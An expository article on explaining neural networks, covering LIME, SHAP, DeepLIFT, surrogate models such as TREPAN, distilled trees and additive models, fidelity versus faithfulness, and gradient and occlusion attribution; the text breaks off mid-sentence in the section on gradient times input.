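# Separate surrogate models for explaining neural networks, and the alternatives to LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT

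## LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and the idea of a second, explanatory model

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated one, called the target model, and then interpret in its place. The target is usually a neural network, and people use a surrogate because the network's own numbers do not show why it gave a particular output. Researchers have built surrogates for neural networks since the 1990s, and they have also developed techniques that explain an output without fitting a second model. The three standard methods, LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT, date from 2016 and 2017 and together use both approaches.

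### What a network computes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Its inputs, called features, might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the measurements in a patient's record, or the words of a sentence, converted to numbers by a lookup table. The features pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. The last layer produces the output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a wolf.

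Someone who has a network's weights can reproduce every output exactly but still not have an explanation. The weights are the same for every input, but what needs explaining is usually the output for one input, and which weights matter for that input depends on which units have positive activations. Weights in the middle of the network are also hard to interpret because they multiply activations that have no names, and large networks have billions of such weights.

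Most explanations of a single output are attributions, which give each feature a score for how much it contributed. The contribution is usually measured against a baseline, a value such as zero, an average or a blurred patch that stands in for a feature when the method treats it as absent. Masking means replacing some features with the baseline and running the target model on the result. A local explanation covers one output, or the model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs.

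### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME needs only the target model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

The procedure starts by cutting the input x into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. A string z′ of ones and zeros records which pieces a copy keeps. LIME draws many such strings at random, makes the masked copy z that belongs to each (for images, it greys out the missing patches), and runs the target model f on every copy. Then it fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

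Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as D grows. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g that uses more than K pieces, so that the user sees a short list. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

The best-known demonstration of LIME used a deliberately flawed classifier. The classifier learned from 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by the background. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

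Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of fitting a linear model to masked patches. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, so no list of patches will reveal it. And if the target model is strongly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no good linear surrogate.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed treating any explanation of an output as a model in its own right, which they called the explanation model. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all used one form of it:

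g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here M is the number of features, z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and φᵢ is that feature's score. The methods differ in how they choose the scores.

Lundberg and Lee took their answer from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the target model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

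φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

A uniqueness theorem supports this choice. Lundberg and Lee required that the scores and φ₀ add up to the actual output, that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. However, the theorem does not specify v, which must define what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's framework, defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the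 known features. In practice, programs usually fill in the missing features with values from a baseline or from other data, as if the features were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated.

The other difficulty is cost. Exact calculation takes 2^M values of v, about a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP gets the same numbers from a regression. It is LIME's weighted linear fit with the complexity penalty removed and the distance-based weights replaced by

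π(z′) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ),

where k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets weight 0.25 and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. For the empty and the complete copy the weight is infinite, which forces g to match the target model exactly at those two points. Over all possible copies the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values; with a sample of copies they are estimates.

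### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal activations instead. DeepLIFT runs the target model on the input and on a baseline, called the reference input, and records the difference in each unit's value between the two runs. If a unit t differs by Δt, the contributions C of the units feeding it must add up to Δt. The multiplier of a feeding unit x is its contribution divided by its own difference, m = C / Δx.

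Two rules cover most networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. If it applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy / Δx, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine like derivatives, so DeepLIFT multiplies them along each path from a feature to the output and then adds up the products. One backward pass computes every feature's multiplier, and a feature's score is its multiplier times the change in the feature.

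DeepLIFT uses finite differences to avoid a weakness of gradients, which measure how fast the output changes for tiny changes in each feature. Once a network has saturated, a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, even if the feature helped bring the output to that level. The Rescale rule has a different weakness. For min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of zero, it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues addressed this with another rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit equally between the two inputs.

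The user chooses the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image for handwritten digits and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA.

### Two functions with the same scores

Two small networks show what such scores leave out. Both have inputs x₁ and x₂, and the task is to explain each network's output at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The first computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is logical AND when the inputs are zeros and ones. The second computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), which is logical OR on the same inputs.

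The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive. In AND, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and the reverse holds in OR. Its average is 0.5 in both cases, and x₂ gets the same value by symmetry.

DeepLIFT also gives each feature 0.5, but calculates it differently. In AND, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 at the reference to 1 at the input, a change of 2, while the output changes by 1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each feature scores 1 × 1/2. A network can compute OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The inner sum then goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is again 1/2. The minus sign before the ReLU cancels the one before each feature, so each feature scores 0.5.

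The third method is an ordinary linear regression on the four corners with equal weights, a stripped-down LIME.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT scores | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Equally weighted linear fit | −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
| R² of that fit | 2/3 | 2/3 |

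Someone who reads only the scores cannot tell whether the output needs both inputs or whether either one is enough. The quality of the fit doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the regression is off by 0.25 at every corner in both. Only the intercept differs, and users rarely look at it.

LIME's distance weights do distinguish AND from OR, because they give more weight to copies close to (1, 1). In the extreme case where the empty copy no longer counts, the fit gives coefficients of 1 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR. Both inputs of OR then look irrelevant, although masking them together changes the output from 1 to 0.

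Both patterns occur in ordinary language. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where the negative signal disappears only if both adjectives are removed. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) uses "take it easy", where masking any one word destroys the meaning "calm down".

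The tie between the scores follows from how the Shapley value treats joint effects. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) puts it in general form, the value takes whatever a set of features produces only in combination and divides it equally among them. In AND the joint effect is 1, so each feature gets half. In OR each feature produces 1 alone, the joint effect is −1 to undo the double counting, and each feature ends with 1 − 0.5. The missing information is the sign of that joint effect, which four runs of the target model reveal:

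v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

This is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found the same thing in language models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions, such as an order to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words (OR), or only if it contained both (AND). Under the OR rule, 97 to 99% of the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest were code words, against 74% for LIME and 64% for removing one word at a time. Under the AND rule, every method scored 96 or 97%. KernelSHAP therefore found the right words, but a reader could not tell from its scores which rule the model had been given. The four-run test gave the correct sign in 98 to 100% of cases.

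Delaunay also tested whether the sign helped a reader. Four other language models had to predict a target model's decisions on 55 notes, many with only some of the code words. Gemma4-31B got 80% right with Shapley scores, no better than with no explanation, and 98% when it also had the signs. A second model improved about as much, the third barely improved, and the fourth didn't improve at all.

The baseline matters as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey work through x₁x₂, another AND, at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0.5. With baseline (1, 0), they are 0 and 1. Both answers are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

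### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target model's. It is usually measured by the agreement rate for class labels and by R² for numerical outputs. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs to the variance of the target model's outputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the target model's average output.

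An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. The literature often confuses faithfulness with fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when its outputs match the model's nearby, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls the comparison of outputs "Output Faithfulness". But a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The AND function then matches the OR network on every example, but a user who takes AND as the explanation will wrongly conclude that the network needs both inputs.

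Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that inferring faithfulness from fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is not true of real models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time to see which sentences affected each model's answer. Between pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Part of the gap arises because agreement on a plain yes or no inflates the first figure, and on questions that both models answered correctly, the correlation was higher for the deletion effects than for the answers. Even so, matching answers are poor evidence that two models reason in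 the same way.

A surrogate can also have a high fidelity score and still miss the part of the network that people care about. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate that matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, which was lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the 8% of variance in its predictions that the surrogate missed.

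Fidelity also depends on where one measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates at 50 points near a small network's decision boundary. Their mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood and about twice that, 0.1094, close to the point being explained.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because, for most networks, nobody knows the true reasons to check against. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) adds that different tests often give different results for the same methods. Lundberg and Lee reported that when volunteers divided credit in simple examples, their answers agreed better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Jacovi and Goldberg call this quality plausibility, which does not establish faithfulness, and they cite Lundberg and Lee among those who confuse the two. They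 also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because explanations simplify, and they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail.

### Four kinds of second model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects using a second model to explain a black box when the stakes are high, and argues for building models that are interpretable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing.

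Researchers have built four kinds of second, explanatory model. An imitator is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, that copies the target model's outputs. A learned explainer is a network trained on many inputs to output an explanation in one forward pass. A replacement model is a copy of a language model with some of its parts replaced by more readable trained ones. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words.

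LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new surrogate model for every input they explain. DeepLIFT computes its scores directly from the target model's weights and activations without fitting a surrogate, although those scores can serve as the coefficients in Lundberg and Lee's additive formula.

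## Copying networks into rules, trees and linear models, from the 1990s

An approach older than LIME fits one surrogate to the whole network. Researchers in the 1990s called this rule extraction. They looked for a set of rules or a small decision tree that classified inputs as the network did and that a person could read in full.

### TREPAN

Some early methods treated each hidden unit in a network as a switch, searched for the combinations of inputs that turned it on, and wrote each combination as an if-then rule. Craven and Shavlik (1996) wrote in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that these rule sets were usually far too complex to understand. Their algorithm, TREPAN, needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier. It builds a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a class at each endpoint, or leaf.

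TREPAN first replaces the true label of every training example with the network's prediction. It then grows the tree from a single leaf, always expanding the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. It is expanded before a node that 5% of inputs reach, with 50% agreement, which scores 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. A user who limits the size of the tree therefore gets the questions expected to increase fidelity the most.

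An ordinary decision tree algorithm has few training examples left for choosing questions deep in the tree. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. When there weren't enough training examples, it generated new ones that satisfied all the earlier questions on the path. It drew each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, so some of the generated examples may be combinations that never occur.

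Each question in a TREPAN tree has the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the classes and adds others as long as they improve the separation. A node becomes a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 questions.

They compared the trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

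| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, with 9 to 12 questions on average, while C4.5 used 155 on the protein-coding data.

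Accuracy cannot stand in for fidelity, because a tree that corrects the network's mistakes becomes more accurate but less faithful to the network. In the promoter row, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples. With only two classes, one of them had to be right each time, and the accuracies imply that it was the tree on about 6% of all test examples and the network on about 9%.

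Later researchers mostly modified earlier methods. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes versions that drop unimportant inputs before growing the tree, use fuzzy conditions, or extend the idea to networks that process graphs.

### Distillation into trees and curves

Another line of work began with engineers who wanted smaller models rather than explanations. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained small, fast models on the outputs of large ones and called this model compression. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues later developed it under the name distillation. The small model learns from the large model's probabilities, which contain more information than a label alone. If a network gives a handwritten digit a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 9% chance of being an 8, the small model also learns which digits look alike.

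Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used distillation to get a model that people could follow. Each node of a soft decision tree has a filter w, a set of weights with one for each pixel, and a bias b. An input x takes the right branch with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent, with a penalty that stops nodes from sending almost everything down one side. The tree's answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the list of filters on the way there. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but then the explanation would involve every filter in the tree.

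On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone. When it also learned from a network's predictions, a method called distillation, it reached 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. On a data set of capital letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks it learned from reached 95.9%. On positions from the game Connect4, distillation raised it from 78.63% to 80.60%. The first filter in the Connect4 tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

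Frosst and Hinton meant people to use the tree instead of the network, not as an explanation of how the network works. They wrote that the tree reaches its decisions in a completely different way.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, wanted to explain the original model, and they returned to TREPAN's problem that few training examples reach the deeper nodes of a tree. Some earlier methods drew random inputs and discarded those that did not reach the node, which left almost no samples for deep nodes. Bastani and colleagues first fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Every question in their tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path to a node confines each feature to an interval. They can calculate the mixture's distribution inside those intervals and sample from it directly.

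Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, their extracted tree almost always agrees with the one the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That ideal tree need not match the network. In tests on five neural networks, their trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, a standard tree algorithm, though sometimes only slightly. On breast cancer data, the F1 scores, which measure agreement by balancing false alarms against misses, were 0.956 for their trees and 0.949 for CART. The trees also varied from run to run, so two people explaining the same model may see noticeably different trees. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly extracted trees from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, using 20,000 samples per node, an average of 67% of the nodes matched between any two trees, compared with 25% for the older sampling method.

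All these algorithms use only the target model's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure. It can distil a suitable network into a tree in polynomial time, which is faster than any known method for learning trees from examples or queries.

A tree is not the only readable form. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive models:

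g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + h_p(x_p).

Each h is a curve that shows how much each value of one feature adds to the output, so a reader can look at one plot per feature. Tan and colleagues chose the curves to minimise the mean squared difference from the network's raw outputs. They built them either from many small trees or from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. The results below are for the tree version.

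| Data set (measure) | Network | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan scores (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Magic, a benchmark data set (AUC) | 94.06 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia risk (AUC) | 82.18 | 82.24 |
| FICO credit risk (AUC) | 79.37 | 79.42 |

Error is the root mean squared error against the true values, so lower is better. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and higher is better.

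In one check, Tan and colleagues trained a network on medical measurements that doctors had divided into ranges, then fitted the surrogate to the same network using the original measurements. The surrogate's curves had steps at the boundaries between the ranges. In another check, they added 1 to the number of bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network, and found a bump of that height in the humidity curve.

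The curves cannot show joint effects. If a network computes x₁x₂ and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product averages to zero for every value of x₁, and it doesn't appear in either curve. Other joint effects are mixed into the curves and change their shape.

The surrogate was still useful for finding suspicious behaviour. On the credit data, the predicted risk should have fallen the longer it had been since a customer last opened an account, but the surrogate's curve showed it rising. Tan and colleagues then varied that feature in the network's inputs, and the network's prediction rose for 70% of customers.

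### What a local surrogate recovers

LIME avoids having to describe a whole network by fitting only the neighbourhood of one input. This requires choosing how large that neighbourhood is and how to sample from it, which users more often leave to the software's default settings than do themselves.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these choices do in the easiest possible case, where the target model is itself linear. They studied tabular LIME, the version for tables of numbers. It cuts each feature's range into bins, four by default, and the surrogate's inputs are ones and zeros that record whether a sampled point falls in the same bin as the input being explained. With many samples, the coefficient of feature j approaches

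β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j)),

where a_j is the feature's true coefficient in the target model. The samples, weighted by their closeness to the input, form a bell curve. The share of it that lies inside the input's bin is α_j, and θ_j is proportional to the difference in the curve's height between the bin's upper and lower edges.

LIME's coefficient for a feature is proportional to the true coefficient a_j, so a feature that the target model ignores gets zero. But the factor that multiplies a_j differs between features and depends on the kernel width, the σ in LIME's weighting formula. For the target model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero.

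Changing the width moves the centre of the weighted bell curve, which lies between the input and the average of the data. At a width of 0.53, the centre fell exactly in the middle of the input's bin for the second feature. The feature's average value was then the same inside the bin as outside it, so knowing whether a point was in the bin did not help predict the output.

Taking more samples doesn't fix this. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that for any target model the coefficients settle on fixed values as the sample grows. If two runs agree, the sample was large enough, but both may have missed the same feature.

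The effect also appears with nonlinear models. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel (2022) explained a random forest's classification of a wine. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight was on points in the same bins as the input. The ranking of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) suggests showing users a range of neighbourhood sizes and how well the surrogate fits at each.

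Burger used a score called Target-Model Skill to measure how well a local surrogate performs where it is supposed to apply. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to that of a constant forecast, so 0 means that the surrogate is no better than always giving the same probability. The average score was 0.742 over the whole sampled neighbourhood, but only 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the input. Only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, so the overall score mostly reflected points farther away.

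The sampled points can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in US census records, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually by containing a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, so the noise makes each value negative half the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. LIME's sampler broke such constraints in only 0.2% of cases, but that test left out capital gains and losses.

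A third experiment by Burger shows that surrogates can fit about equally well and still give different explanations. Burger used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people and varied how LIME got its samples. Shuffling each feature separately among a person's nearest neighbours changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, but the surrogate's error on nearby real records only went from 0.00642 to 0.00656. Even a second random draw from the same neighbours changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

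A more flexible surrogate reduces the error. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) replaced LIME's linear formula with a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. They drew their samples from a ball around the input, a technique taken from LEMON, an earlier method with a linear surrogate. Across five data sets and three target models, one of them a neural network, the error was 32% lower on average than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. The 32% is roughly the gain from the hinges, because both methods use the same sampling. They scored all three methods on points drawn the way LEMON draws its samples, which may have put LIME at a disadvantage. They measured only how well the surrogate's outputs matched the target model's, and Burger's results give little reason to assume that the coefficients also became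 more reliable.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin's objection, published in a journal in 2019, applies to any surrogate with some error, however low. An explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Rudin considers that unacceptable for decisions about bail or medical treatment, and warns that explaining black boxes can entrench bad practice. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data have a modest number of meaningful features.

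Bastani and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2017, writing that interpretable models are often less accurate. The results above support each view on some datasets. Tan and colleagues' additive models ranked cases as well as the networks did for pneumonia and credit risk, so there was no reason to keep the networks for these decisions, which are the high-stakes kind that concerns Rudin. For bike rentals, the additive model's error was more than twice the network's, and Frosst and Hinton's tree was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the network on letters. But these models were copies of networks, and an interpretable model trained directly on the data might do better.

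Another reply to Rudin is that her advice is for people who build models. A regulator or researcher who has to examine someone else's network can't replace it, but they can still use an imperfect surrogate to decide where to look. Tan and colleagues' credit example worked because they tested their findings on the network itself. Rudin's objection is strongest when nobody runs such a test and the surrogate's output becomes the official reason for a decision.

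### Simplified models outside their training data

Since TREPAN, the standard way to judge a surrogate has been to compare its outputs with the network's. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists 34 papers from 1995 to 2024 in its entry on this method. Researchers usually compare the outputs on data similar to what they used to fit the surrogate, so it is unclear whether the two would also match on other data.

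Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the models on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its partner. They did this using attention, in which each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of earlier positions. The comparison determines how much information the position takes from each.

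Friedman and colleagues then simplified the trained models using common interpretability methods, such as compressing the second layer's keys and queries to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

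On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was correct about 75% of the time. A version compressed to eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the model needed for new strings.

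A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. In one such model, each position took information only from its best match. That model was slightly more accurate than the original on deep nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated how well the original generalised.

They repeated the compression on four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The compressed models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In those cases, compressing a single attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the correct bracket.

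These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one internal part at a time instead of training a separate surrogate. But a tree or an additive model also depends on the inputs used to fit it, so researchers should likewise compare it with the target model on inputs of a different kind before using it to predict the target model's behavior there.

### High fidelity and the task itself

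Friedman and colleagues compared the simplified model with the original. Eshbaugh asked whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what the network learned about the task. Eshbaugh's linearity score, λ, is the R² between a network's outputs and those of the linear function that best fits them.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy samples of y = x·sin(x), a curve that no straight line fits. The network explained 98% of the variance, and λ was −0.01, as expected. On the medical insurance data, λ was 0.92, but the surrogate predicted real costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them.

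That result is evidence about the network as well as about fidelity. If a network had learned the true average cost for every combination of features, its best linear copy would be the same as the best linear model of the data. The surrogate can therefore do worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data only because it copies the network's systematic errors or because the two models were fitted differently. A surrogate that copies the network's errors still describes the network well, and it misleads only people who use it to learn about insurance costs.

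Eshbaugh's test on California house prices shows the same distinction under changed conditions. The network learned from districts in the middle 80% of the income range. Eshbaugh then tested it and its linear surrogate on other districts from that range, on the poorest 10% and on the richest 10%. In the poorest districts the linearity score λ fell to 0.289, a clear warning that the surrogate no longer described the network. λ was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest districts, but the surrogate's error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle and 0.086 lower in the richest districts. The network's own error rose from 0.519 to 0.927 in the richest districts, which the linearity score did not reveal.

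## Attribution by gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, from 2013

A surrogate is a different model from the network it explains, so its users always have to check how well the two match. Other methods avoid that question by computing scores from the network itself. Some use its gradients or activations, while others only run it on altered copies of the input. Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2018. They can still mislead, because they measure different things that are all called importance.

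### Gradients and occlusion

The software that trains networks already calculates gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature, in a backward pass that works from the output to the input one layer at a time. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same calculation to explain image classifiers. In a linear model, the weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image x₀ its score S for a class is roughly

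S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

The absolute value of each number in w is the attribution. A colour pixel has three such numbers, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. One backward pass produces the whole map.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out a weakness of gradient maps. If the target model is linear, the gradient is the weight vector w for every image, so a linear robin detector would get the same map for a robin and for an empty sky.

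Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried something more direct. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This is occlusion, and the score of a patch p is

f(x) − f(x with p replaced by the baseline).

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the text on the car produced the strongest response in one of the later layers, but covering a wheel most reduced the probability of the correct class. A strong activation is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it.

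Occlusion runs the target model once for each position of the square that covers part of the image. A 64-by-64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224-pixel image has 441 positions. The user must also choose the square's size, and a small square may never hide enough of a large object to change the output.

### Saturation

The AND network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the OR network, min(1, x₁ + x₂), show what gradients and occlusion have in common. The input is again (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

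In AND, the sum inside the ReLU is 1, which is positive, so a small increase in either input raises the output by the same amount, and both gradients are 1. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives 1 and 1. In OR, x₁ + x₂ is 2 and the output stops rising at 1, so a small change in either input has no effect, and both gradients are 0. Removing one input leaves the other, which keeps the output at 1, so occlusion also gives 0 and 0. LIME gave the same scores in the extreme case where the empty copy had no weight.

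The zeros in OR come from saturation, the problem DeepLIFT was designed to avoid. The inputs have already raised the output to its maximum, so a score of zero can mean either that the network ignores a feature or that another feature would have the same effect. The scores are also wrong as shares of the output. In both networks the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, but the scores add up to 2 in AND and 0 in OR.

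Occlusion changes the input by more than the tiny amount a gradient considers, so it can sometimes detect an effect that the gradient misses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but replacing x with a baseline of 0 changes the output by 1. The larger change doesn't help with OR when both inputs are 1, because the second input keeps the output at 1. Similarly, if one of two dogs in a photograph is covered, the network can still recognise the other.

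### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

People who check a linear model usually look at each weight multiplied by the feature's value, since that product is what the feature adds to the output. The equivalent for a network is gradient times input:

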